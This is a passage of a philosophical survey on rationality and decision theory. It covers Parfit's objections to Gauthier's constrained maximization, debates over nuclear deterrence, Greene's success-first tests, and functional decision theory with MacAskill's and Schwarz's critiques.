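Parfit tests this view on threats. Two people are stranded on a desert island, and each can read the other's reasoning. The man turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and plans to enslave the woman by threatening to set off a bomb. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she does. He can see that threatening her is now pointless, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition, they will both die.

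Whether she should keep the coconut depends on how the rationality of an act follows from the value of the disposition behind it. Parfit tries out three principles on Gauthier's behalf.

On the earliest view, it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent acquired it because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better. The woman acquired hers for that reason, so it is rational for her to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. Parfit quotes his response to the example in *Morals by Agreement*: "We are unmoved".

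Gauthier later added that she must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. She loses that reason when the man makes his fatal threat, so she can hand over the coconut. This is close to Gauthier's test for the toxin, which compares keeping a commitment with never having made one. But Parfit supposes that the woman would have died some time ago if she hadn't become a threat-ignorer. Say that this was ten years ago and she can expect another forty years if she survives today.

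| | Years of life since then |
|---|---|
| She never became a threat-ignorer | 0 |
| She became one, and keeps the coconut | 10 |
| She became one, and hands it over | 50 |

Her disposition has made her life go better even if she dies now, because ten years are better than none. The revised principle therefore still implies that keeping the coconut is rational, even though handing it over would give her forty more years. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, to rule out the objection that she would be better off dead than enslaved.

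Gauthier says that any exception to her disposition to ignore threats, even one that may seem sensible, such as for cases where ignoring them would be disastrous, might have made the disposition less valuable when she acquired it. Parfit gives another reason for not allowing the exception. If she may ignore threats only when doing so isn't too bad for her, others may keep their promises only when doing so isn't too bad for them, and Gauthier's defense of promise-keeping fails.

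On the remaining principle, it is rational to act on a disposition if the agent has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better *now*. This gives the right answer about the coconut. But Parfit points out that trustworthiness mainly benefits people while they are negotiating agreements, which they often have to keep later. The two periods can overlap, so a borrower who repays one loan while applying for another benefits from being trustworthy when she repays. The farmer on his way to Florida and the traveler on his doorstep get no such benefit. Both would be better off if they lost the disposition for just long enough to cheat, so this principle gives them no reason to keep their word.

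Gauthier might reply that a truly trustworthy man can't shut the door on the driver, and that it can't be rational to do the impossible. Parfit answers with a threat-ignorer who finds that she can't bring herself to give up the coconut. Her inability may excuse her from some criticism, but it doesn't make choosing death rational. When we judge whether an act was rational, we treat a person as able to do otherwise if nothing but her own desires or dispositions prevented it. If determinism is true and we don't do this, every act will count as rational.

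Gauthier therefore seems to need the principle about benefit overall. It gives the traveler a reason to pay, since he is far better off than if he had never committed himself, but the same reasoning implies that the woman should die. Most people would say the cases differ because the traveler owes the driver something and the woman owes the bomber nothing. Gauthier can't assume this difference, because he is trying to show that even people with no moral feelings have reason to keep their agreements.

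### The robber who sees the drug

The story about the drug raises a more general problem for Gauthier. In what Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he opens his safe. Even if the man opens it, the robber may kill the whole family so that they can't identify him. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him and he can't call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. But until the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

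Both philosophers agree that he should take the drug. Gauthier claims that the crazy acts that follow are rational too, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. If so, the acts have good effects and would also be rational on the Self-interest Theory, so the two theories don't differ on this case.

Parfit therefore changes one detail, so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The robber is already convinced, so burning the manuscripts does nothing to persuade him.

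Suppose that making the robber see that threats are useless is worth 1,000 to the man, and that losing his manuscripts makes him 50 worse off. The drug leaves him 950 better off than if he hadn't taken it, and on Gauthier's view this is enough to make the burning rational. But the whole 1,000 comes from what the robber saw, and burning the manuscripts only takes 50 away.

The traveler's gains and losses follow the same pattern. The driver rescued him because of the disposition she saw in him, and paying her afterward only loses him $1,000.

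On Gauthier's view, the harm an act does mustn't outweigh the benefit of the disposition, so it wouldn't be rational for the man to kill his children. Within that limit, an act can be rational however crazy it is. Parfit notes that Hume at least required a rational agent to be *trying* to achieve his aims. On Gauthier's view, this man could be rational even if he were trying to defeat his own aims, or chose an act because he believed it was irrational.

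Gauthier's defenders can resist the comparison with the traveler in two ways. One is to argue that the robber cares only whether the man will open the safe, not what happens to the manuscripts, and that the burning is a by-product of the drug. The driver does care about being paid, and she would have left the traveler in the desert if she hadn't expected it. Paying is therefore much more closely connected with what she rewarded than the burning is with what deterred the robber. This difference is real, but the traveler still gains nothing by paying once he is home.

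The other is to say that the drugged man isn't deliberating. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier judges acts by the way of deliberating that supports them, which seems to leave out acts that a drug produces directly. But we can imagine a different drug that leaves the man calm and makes him deliberate by working out what would best serve his aims and then doing the opposite. If the robber knows this and leaves, the man has benefited from deliberating this way, and Gauthier would again have to call the burning rational.

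Parfit also reports Gauthier's suggestion that "rationality" is a technical term in their debate, so it doesn't matter if Gauthier's verdict sounds odd. Parfit replies that he was using the word in its ordinary sense. Besides, Gauthier claims the case shows that some of our ordinary ideas about rationality are mistaken, and he couldn't show this just by giving the word a new meaning.

### Kagan's dilemma

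Cases like these might not settle the matter if Gauthier had a strong enough argument for his view. As Parfit reconstructs it, the original argument starts from the theory that Gauthier wants to replace:

1. According to the Self-interest Theory, it is rational to do whatever is expected to be best for oneself.
2. It would be better for us to believe Gauthier's view than to believe the Self-interest Theory.
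3. So, according to the Self-interest Theory, it is rational to make ourselves believe Gauthier's view.
4. So Gauthier's view is true.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that this argument fails whether the Self-interest Theory is true or false. If the theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs the theory recommends.

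Parfit also questions the second step. The Self-interest Theory already recommends becoming trustworthy when this is best for us, so its followers can acquire the same useful dispositions as Gauthier's. The two groups disagree only about whether the resulting acts are rational. It may be harder to become disposed to do something one considers irrational. That gives people a practical reason to want to believe Gauthier, much as Alice's raise gave her a reason to want low confidence, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

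Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued for his view directly. Parfit says that if Gauthier still relies on the benefits of believing his view, he has to assume that a belief about rationality is true whenever it is in our interests to hold it. Gauthier rejects this assumption, because a demon could reward false beliefs about rationality. Parfit's demon rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. Even without a demon, one person might benefit from a belief about rationality and another from its opposite, and the two beliefs can't both be true.

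Gauthier makes a better argument in *Assure and Threaten*. He says that a way of deliberating is rational *because* using it serves the agent's aims, and that there is no separate standard for the acts it supports. He doesn't claim that his theory is true because people benefit from believing it. Kagan's dilemma doesn't refute Gauthier's argument, but he can no longer use the Self-interest Theory to support it. He admits that his opponents' position is consistent, but mainly objects, as he does with the toxin, that their kind of rationality defeats itself.

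Parfit sees nothing wrong with a theory on which rationality can be a curse. Gauthier accepts that good reasoning about facts would be a curse if someone rewarded bad reasoning. He could avoid this by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning benefits the reasoner, but he rightly doesn't. Parfit thinks Gauthier should say the same about action. This argument would succeed if acts and beliefs were alike in this respect, but Gauthier denies that they are.

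### The exchange over nuclear retaliation

Gauthier's other main argument comes from the debate about nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considered a nation that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will only cause more deaths. In 1984 Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form this intention, it is also rational to carry it out.

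David Lewis replied in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984) that he judges the rationality of the intention and the rationality of the act separately. He thinks it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfill.

Gauthier called this inconsistent. He argued that calling an act irrational means saying it should not be performed, and that nobody can accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis agrees with him about what "irrational" means. But forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so Lewis can consistently say that the nation should form the intention and should not retaliate. Forming the intention may lead to retaliation, which is unfortunate but doesn't make his position inconsistent.

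Parfit thinks that the word "requires" is misleading here. Deterrence needs only the intention to retaliate, because if it succeeds, nobody retaliates. The traveler does have to expect that he will pay, but by the time he pays, his policy has already got him home. In both cases, Parfit regards the act as an unwelcome side effect. We can say that the act "should" happen, meaning that things should be such that it will, and still think that the person who does it acts irrationally.

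In a footnote, Lewis offers Gauthier a better argument than the one Gauthier used. A person can't form an intention just by muttering "I shall". She has to give herself a desire that will move her to act. But once her desire to retaliate is strong enough, retaliating gets her what she wants, and so it is rational. Lewis replies that it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies the desire she implanted but doesn't serve her desires as a whole. If a hypnotist gave the traveler a craving to hand over $1,000, paying would satisfy the craving but go against everything else he wanted.

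Lewis doesn't think actual nuclear deterrence is like the philosophers' case. He argues that after a large attack, a commander couldn't know how much of his country was left, or that a counterattack would be useless, since it might disarm the enemy or stop the war. Lewis thinks an intention to counterattack only if it seems right at the time is frightening enough to deter anyone, and that acting on this intention isn't paradoxical.

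By 1994, Gauthier had withdrawn his defense of retaliation. He imagines two farmers who share the upkeep of a lane. The first proposes to stop helping because he expects the second to maintain it alone. The second threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if the first stops. If the threat fails and the second farmer carries it out, he will have no usable lane. He would rather maintain the lane alone than lose it, so carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it.

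When an assurance works, by contrast, the farmer gets the help he wanted and learns nothing to suggest that giving the assurance was a mistake. On Gauthier's revised account, it is therefore rational to honor most useful assurances but not to carry out most failed threats.

The revision also rules out some assurances people would like to give. Gauthier supposes that a farmer gets 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbor help each other, he has an 80 percent chance of getting 8 and a 20 percent chance of getting 0. He can expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from this, so he would like to promise to return the neighbor's help. But if he is unlucky, returning it will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5. Honoring the promise would then be irrational, so he can't sincerely make it. The most he can promise is to help if he is lucky. The neighbor gets 9 if he harvests alone, 10 if the farmer returns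 his help, and 0 if the farmer doesn't. He can expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from this promise, so he turns it down.

Gauthier tries to repair this by evaluating whole policies. If the farmer makes ten such agreements and eight of them turn out well, he gets 64, compared with 50 for always harvesting alone. Returning the help in a bad year can then be rational, because he is still better off than if he had never adopted the policy.

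Some threats become rational in the same way. Suppose a firm's policy of retaliating against price cuts has earned it $10 million. If retaliating this time costs $2 million, the firm is still $8 million ahead. But if carrying out a threat would be a catastrophe that outweighed what the policy had gained, the agent shouldn't carry it out, and so she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier calls such threats "apocalyptic" and admits that making one might have saved her from serious misfortune, so his rational agents, too, can sometimes end up worse off because they are rational.

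This brings Gauthier closer to Lewis, since both now deny that carrying out a pointless and catastrophic threat would be rational. They still disagree about forming the intention to carry it out. Lewis thinks forming it may be right, while Gauthier thinks a rational agent who sees what the intention involves cannot form it.

The policy test doesn't help with Parfit's threat-ignorer. Her policy saved her life ten years ago, so even if she dies now, she will have done better than if she had never adopted it.

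### Can a rational person keep a disposition she could drop?

In another criticism of Gauthier, *Two Gauthiers?*, Duncan MacIntosh (1989) asks whether an agent can get rid of a cooperative disposition. Suppose that the farmer has acquired one and his neighbor has already helped him. The farmer already has the benefit of the disposition, and the best one to have now is a disposition to leave for Florida. If he can switch, then by Gauthier's own standard he should, and it will be rational for him not to return the help. If he can't switch, he will return it, but only because something in him forces him to. MacIntosh argues that returning the help is then neither rational nor voluntary, although Gauthier says it is both.

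MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, considers several replies Gauthier might give. One is that an earlier commitment is binding if it was worth making at the time. But the farmer could now commit to keeping his advantage and leaving, which is also worth doing. If commitments bind us because they are worth making, the latest one seems to take priority. Another reply is that the farmer should have whatever disposition is best overall. MacIntosh answers that "overall" has to mean from now on, and that the best disposition from now on changes once the neighbor has helped.

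A more promising reply is that the farmer has no reason to reconsider. He always knew that he would reach this point, and everything has gone as he planned. He is free to drop his intention, but he has learned nothing that would justify dropping it. MacIntosh accepts that the farmer foresaw all the facts, but says that what the disposition can still bring about has changed. The dispute is then about what justifies reconsidering. The farmer can rationally keep his word if reconsidering requires new information, but not if it is enough that keeping the intention has no further benefit.

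McClennen avoids the choice between force and inconsistency with his theory of *resolute choice*. A resolute person adopts a plan and later carries it out because it is her plan. Her preferences among acts depend partly on the context, which includes the plan and what others have done because of it. A resolute traveler, asked out of the blue, would rather have $1,000 than not, but on his doorstep he prefers paying as agreed to shutting the door. He does what he most prefers, even though he would rank the outcomes differently if he considered them apart from how they came about, so McClennen thinks it may be misleading to call such a person a "constrained" maximizer.

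MacIntosh's own solution is similar. He argues that in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma between people who can read each other, each player has reason to acquire a preference for cooperating with those who share it. He calls a set of preferences rational if having a different set would not satisfy it better. Once a player has acquired the preference for cooperating, she most wants to cooperate, so cooperating is rational under the ordinary theory of rational choice, without Gauthier's revision.

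Both solutions depend on the claim that a preference can be rational because it is useful to have. Sobel (1993) rejects this claim in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. He thinks a preference is rational if it would survive full reflection on the thing preferred, regardless of the effects of having the preference. Suppose that only people who don't want wealth ever become wealthy. Someone could still rationally want wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, even though she would be more likely to get it if she stopped wanting it. Sobel therefore distinguishes having a rational preference from having a reason to cultivate one, much as Parfit distinguishes a rational act from a useful disposition.

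Changing the traveler's preferences also changes the question, because if he wants to pay, nobody needs to persuade him that paying is rational. "Make yourself want to pay" may be excellent advice for his next desert crossing, but it doesn't settle what he should do if he is home and would still rather keep the money.

### What each side has to give up

The disagreement is easier to follow if we list four claims about the traveler that can't all be true:

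1. It was rational for him to adopt the disposition to pay.
2. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. It is irrational to do something when one knows that another available act would better serve one's aims.
4. On the doorstep, shutting the door would serve his aims better than paying.

Gauthier has to reject the third claim. He can then say that paying is rational even though it leaves the traveler $1,000 poorer, but he must either explain why burning the manuscripts isn't rational too or accept that it is.

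Parfit and Lewis reject the second. They have to accept that a rational person may have good reason to make herself act irrationally later, and that she may do badly if she can't.

MacIntosh and McClennen deny the fourth, at least for someone with the right preferences. They need to give a reason, other than its usefulness, to think the preference for paying is rational.

One can also reject the first. According to Lewis, Anthony Kenny does this for deterrence, concluding that it is wrong to form the intention to retaliate. This is hard to believe in the traveler's case, since he would probably die in the desert otherwise.

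Parfit's revised version of Schelling's Case is a strong reason to reject the second claim as a general rule. It doesn't rule out some narrower versions, such as one covering only sincere assurances that have worked out as planned. But a disposition's usefulness can't justify the narrower rule, because the drugged man's disposition was useful too.

### Two ways to confuse the act with the disposition

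The usefulness of a disposition doesn't by itself show that acting on it is rational. Someone who has followed the argument for becoming trustworthy may tell the traveler on his doorstep, "Being the kind of man who pays saved your life, so it's rational to pay." His disposition did save his life, but he is already home and would stay there even if he refused to pay. He may have other reasons to pay, such as gratitude or a moral duty to keep his promise. Those reasons would need their own justification, and they might apply just as well if the driver had picked him up without reading his disposition.

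The opposite mistake is to infer that a disposition is useless because it leads to an irrational act. Someone convinced that paying is irrational may tell the traveler at the roadside not to become a man who pays. With the earlier figures, the traveler would give up a disposition worth $899,100 for one worth $100,000. The adviser is right that the disposition will probably cost him $1,000, but the $899,100 already includes that loss. As Parfit explains, the value of a disposition includes the effects of the acts it leads to. If it is still the best one to have, its other benefits outweigh the losses from those acts, and anyone who rejects it because of those losses is counting them twice.

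## Comparing decision theories by how well their followers do

A driver who can read travelers in the desert leaves behind most of those who would not pay her, and most two-boxers in Newcomb's problem get only $1,000. One-boxers therefore often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" The question has some force, because a decision theory is meant to help people get what they want. But a theory's followers can do well for reasons unrelated to it, so their wealth counts in its favor only if following it made them rich.

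### Greene's two experiments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, suggests testing decisions the way a pharmacist tests drugs. A pharmacist varies the treatment, keeps everything else the same, and counts how many patients recover. A decision theorist can run the trial in her head, because the description of the problem specifies what would happen. But she has to choose what to vary, and the result depends on that choice.

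Suppose she varies the *act*. She takes 200 people who are already standing in front of the boxes, half of whom have the million in their opaque box. Within each half, she tells 50 people to take one box and 50 to take both. Those who take both average $501,000 and those who take one average $500,000, so taking both adds $1,000.

Now suppose she varies the theory people follow. Before the predictor examines anyone, she trains 100 people to follow a theory that recommends taking one box and 100 to follow a theory that recommends taking both. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, those trained to take one box average $990,000 and those trained to take both average $11,000.

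Both experiments measure causes and effects, so someone can favor one-boxing without being an evidential theorist. Greene concludes that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about whether to study acts or theories, not about the right formula for expected utility.

The approach owes something to Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. According to standard game theory, they should pick at random, which succeeds half the time. Most people say "heads", so they match more than half the time. Schelling thought that if some rule gets better results than chance, the best such rule is rational, however people justify it.

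Greene prefers to vary the theory when the question is whether a choice is rational. He finds it odd that, of two people with the same goals, abilities, information and luck, one should do worse because they are rational. He also wants to cover people with little time to think. An act has the same results however someone arrived at it, so an experiment on acts can't show which way of deciding suits such people. But neither experiment can show which of the two experiments measures rationality. A causal theorist can accept both results and say that rational people do worse in Newcomb's problem, and Greene thinks causal theorists should say this.

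*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a formula for the value of following a theory *d*:

E[U(*d*)] = *x* × P(agent takes both boxes under *d*) + *z* × [1 − P(predictor foresees both boxes under *d*)]

Here *x* is the $1,000 and *z* is the million. If the theory completely determines the prediction, a one-boxing theory is worth $1,000,000 and a two-boxing theory $1,000. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, the second term is the same for both, and the two-boxing theory is worth $1,000 more. If the theory partly influences the prediction, the one-boxing theory does better when following it raises the chance of finding the million by more than *x*/*z*, or a tenth of a percentage point.

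The experiment on theories favors one-boxing only if people can adopt the theory before the predictor reads them. Greene accepts this. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, the agent's theory can't have affected it. In that case, an experiment that assigned theories before the forecast would test whatever produced the agent, which Greene calls an "agent generator", rather than how well the agent makes decisions.

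### Testing theories when beliefs are uncertain or mistaken

Most theorists judge a choice by what the agent believed, but her winnings depend on the facts. Nozick originally described a being in whose predictions the agent has "enormous confidence", but she could have that confidence even if the being were often wrong. If the being is a fraud that fills the box by tossing a coin, two-boxers will average $1,000 more than one-boxers. That would hardly settle what was rational for someone with good reason to trust the being.

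Greene deals with this in three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, including her probabilities and what she thinks causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that the real chances match her probabilities. Greene calls this an idealized experimental resolution.
3. Vary the acts or the theories in that situation and compare the average results.

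Suppose the agent is 70 percent confident that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and 30 percent confident that it guesses by tossing a coin. Her probability that it will be right is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.843, so in the imagined trial the predictor gets 84.3 percent of people right. Followers of a one-boxing theory then average $843,000, and followers of a two-boxing theory average $158,000. These averages are the same even if the real predictor is a fraud.

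For some problems, it is hard to imagine such a situation if we vary the act. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. Once he leans toward Aleppo, he has reason to expect Death there and to prefer Damascus, but leaning toward Damascus then gives him reason to prefer Aleppo. His beliefs about what each act would cause keep changing, so there are no settled beliefs for the situation to match. It is easier to vary the theory. Nearly everyone dies whatever theory they follow, so if one city is more pleasant, the better theory is the one whose followers spend their last day there.

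### When the agent can see the million

Evidential theorists take one box in Newcomb's problem and get rich, but Greene thinks this doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success disappears when both boxes are transparent. In this version, which Gibbard and Harper described, the agent sees the $1,000 in one box and either a million or nothing in the other before she chooses. The predictor put the million there if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind when she saw the million.

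A causal theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An evidential theorist now does the same. She uses probabilities given everything she knows, including that the million is there, so its probability is 1 whether she supposes that she takes one box or both. Her choice therefore can't be evidence about the money. If the second box is empty, both theorists take the $1,000.

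In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, evidential and causal decision theorists would both take the $1,000 even if they saw the million in the second box. A reliable predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues calculated that with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, these theorists can expect about $11,000, while someone who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million can expect $990,010. The objection "Why aren't you rich?" can therefore be raised against both theories.

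In Greene's terms, an evidential theorist compares acts, holding fixed only what the act gives no evidence about. The prediction can therefore vary with the act when the box is opaque, but it is held fixed when the agent can see the money.

| What we vary | What we hold fixed | Best choice, opaque box | Best choice, transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Everything the act can't cause | Both | Both |
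| Act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One | Both |
| Theory | Everything the theory can't cause | One | One |

Few existing theories recommend one box in both versions. McClennen's resolute chooser takes one box if she resolved to do so before the prediction, but in the usual story she hears about the predictor only when she is offered the boxes, so she has made no resolution and takes both. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory recommends that, even without a resolution, she act on the strategy she would have bound herself to, judged by the probabilities she had before seeing any evidence.

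Greene objects that those probabilities may not exist. Suppose the prediction happens at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent who binds herself to taking one box gains nearly $1 million if it is still before noon and loses $1,000 if it isn't. By the causal formula, she should bind herself only if the chance that it is before noon is above about 1 in 1,000. But an agent with no evidence has no sensible way to estimate that chance. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might solve the problem, because it doesn't depend on where the agent is in time.

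### How functional decision theory works

A functional theorist doesn't ask which act would have the best effects, or which would be the best news. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares have her ask which *output of her decision process* would lead to the best outcome. She reasons as follows:

1. Her decision is the output of a function, meaning a fixed rule that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act.
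2. Other things may depend on the same function. A good predictor has a model of her, and the model returns what she would return.
3. For each option, she imagines that the function returns it, and changes everything that depends on the function to match. She leaves everything else as it was.
4. She does whatever has the best expected outcome.

To explain the second step, which is the unusual one, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, although neither affects the other. They say that both results "subjunctively depend" on the same function.

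This is why a functional theorist cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect psychological twin, just as a program following her theory would against its copy. A causal theorist defects, since her choice has no causal effect on her twin's.

An evidential theorist would cooperate too. To show how the theories differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99 percent of those who have it. People without the lesion have a 1 percent chance of the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

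Suppose that if she learned that she smoked, she would be 80 percent sure she had the lesion, and if she learned that she didn't, she would be 20 percent sure. Her chance of avoiding the cancer is then 20.6 percent if she smokes and 79.4 percent if she refrains. On the simplest evidential calculation, smoking is worth $207,000 and refraining is worth $794,000, so she refrains and gives up a harmless pleasure. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and imagining a different output doesn't change her chance of having it. Greene's experiments also favor smoking, because neither her act nor her theory affects the lesion.

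Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a causal theorist should see a difference between the lesion problem and the predictor problem. She would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, but she would reject a binding commitment not to smoke. This shows that the two problems differ before the prediction is made, but a causal theorist can add that they no longer differ afterward.

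The same reasoning applies when the agent can see the million. She imagines her function returning "one box" when she sees the million. The predictor's model of her would have returned that too, so taking one box is by far the more profitable policy. She leaves the $1,000, even though she can see it is safe to take.

The traveler on his doorstep reasons in the same way. If his function returns "pay" in this situation, the driver would probably have rescued him, and if it returns "don't pay", she would probably have left him in the desert. He therefore pays, although he is already home, and he needs no prior resolution, training or commitment to do so. In a later peer-reviewed paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that the theory handles counterexamples to both of its rivals, including a case in which the best act is causally dominated.

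### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks the theory sometimes gives terrible advice. He describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note explaining that it expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

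MacAskill says that a follower of functional decision theory takes Left. If her decision function returns "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in that box. Even if she values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left costs her $10 million × 10⁻²⁴ on average, far less than a cent, while a policy of taking Right costs her about $100. But in this case the bomb is already in the Left box, so she will die if she takes it.

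He bases his objection on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. When an agent is certain which state she is in and what each act would bring her, she should choose the act that brings her most. Causal and evidential theory both satisfy this principle. Functional theory violates it in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent gives up a visible $1,000, and again in the traveler's case. Someone who thinks the traveler should pay has therefore already rejected the principle. The bomb case differs in that the loss from rejecting it is much larger.

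Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, replies that a decision problem should include some account of how people get into it. If a trillion trillion people would take Left, about one of them dies and the rest save $100 each. Demski judges a policy by its average outcome, using the probabilities the agent had before she saw anything, and by that measure taking Left is best. MacAskill objects that earlier probabilities can be out of date. If someone used to think she preferred avocado to hummus but has since learned that she prefers hummus, she shouldn't order avocado. Demski answers that she wouldn't, because the best policy in advance is to order whichever she turns out to prefer. This answers the example, but the person facing the bomb can still object that the average doesn't describe her own case.

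Another commenter points out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it, and a bomb in the real box can only mean that the predictor made a mistake. The real agent can then take Right and survive without affecting the prediction. The problem is difficult when the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

In that version, some defenders say the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is disposed to take Left, a real version of her would almost never see a bomb, so she is probably simulated, and taking Left saves her real self $100. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines a related idea for causal theorists. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem gives herself an even chance of being the predictor's model and cares about the real person's money. Taking one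 box gains $1,000,000 if she is the model and loses $1,000 if she isn't, so even causal theory favors it.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) rejects this defense in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows she isn't the simulation. And if she were the simulation and cared only about herself, saving a real person $100 wouldn't benefit her. A defender can reject the stipulation or say that the agent cares about her real self, but then the advice depends on the predictor's model and what the agent wants.

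### What to do and what kind of agent to be

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published most of his comments. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a man who will be ruined unless he pays a blackmailer $1. The man is certain that nothing like this will happen to him again. According to functional decision theory, he should refuse, because a reliable blackmailer would probably have left him alone if he were someone who refused. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to a man already being threatened, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

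Schwarz agrees that an *engineer* building an agent should consider which problems the agent will face because of how it decides. But he thinks that, instead of an agent that follows functional decision theory, she would do better to build one that follows causal decision theory, cares about other people and is too proud to give in to blackmailers. These motives would lead it to cooperate with its twin and refuse to pay blackmailers, so it would rarely be threatened. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises in a world like ours.

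MacAskill more directly accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of confusing two questions. Like Holly Smith, he separates the standard for a right act from the procedure a person would do best to use. He thinks that causal and evidential theory are standards for acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that functional theory is a good procedure. He prefers to apply causal theory separately to each thing being evaluated, such as an act or a character trait. Under this *global* causal theory, a person can be right to become cooperative but wrong to cooperate with a twin.

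Yudkowsky and Soares resist this separation. They say anyone would be pleased to hear that their daughter followed functional decision theory, because its followers get more of what they want. They argue that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill replies that the theory he would want a daughter to follow depends on the world she lives in. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory.

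The daughter argument is a good reason to want someone to have the theory before others read her. As an argument that each recommended act is rational, it has the same weakness as Gauthier's, since Parfit's drugged man also benefits from his disposition. But Yudkowsky and Soares aren't committed to calling everything the drugged man does rational. The robber leaves because he sees the man take the drug, not because of any prediction about whether the man will burn his manuscripts. He would still leave if the man's function returned "don't burn them", but the driver's decision depends on whether the traveler's function returns "pay". Functional theory can therefore recommend paying without recommending the burning, a distinction Gauthier found hard to make.

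### When two processes run the same function

All these verdicts require knowing what depends on the agent's function, and MacAskill thinks there is often no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the two calculators give opposite answers. If it means "positive" there, they give the same answers in different notation. The calculators are the same physical objects in either case, so on MacAskill's view, whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people read their displays.

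One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post replies that the calculators run the same algorithm with different labels, and points to the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system implements a computation. This seems right for the calculators, because anyone who knows what one shows can work out what the other shows. MacAskill anticipates such accounts and worries that they count too many systems as running the same algorithm. If some part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing whenever she imagined a different choice.

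Predictors that don't copy the agent's reasoning present a more practical difficulty. Suppose that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor checks only where the agent is from. Its forecasts can then be better than chance, which is enough for Newcomb's problem. But the agent's nationality doesn't depend on her decision function, so a follower of functional decision theory should apparently take both boxes, just as she smokes in the smoking lesion case. Demski suggested that defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its original motivation, because people who favor taking one box don't usually ask how the predictor works.

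MacAskill also describes a series of cases between the lesion and the predictor. In the first, a physical process both inclines people toward one box and causes the million to be there. In the next, someone looks at the process and puts the money in by hand, and in each later case she understands a little more of what she is doing. At some point in the series, a functional decision theorist has to switch from taking two boxes to taking one. MacAskill finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

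Even when a predictor clearly models the agent, she has to imagine her function returning something it doesn't return. Schwarz points out that this is like imagining a false result in arithmetic. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so if her function returned "both boxes", the second box would both be empty and contain a million. Schwarz asks why she doesn't instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent* who takes both boxes, which is at least possible. But according to Bentham's Bulldog, replacing impossible suppositions with ordinary evidence turns the theory into a form of evidential decision theory, and its followers would give up smoking because of the lesion.

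Levinstein and Soares concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of the theory will need an account of these impossible suppositions and of how similar two algorithms are, but they say the classic problems can be solved without one. This is reasonable for exact copies, since there is little doubt about what the twin will do. It is less convincing for the traveler, because a driver who reads his face isn't running anything much like his reasoning.

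### Choosing a measure of performance

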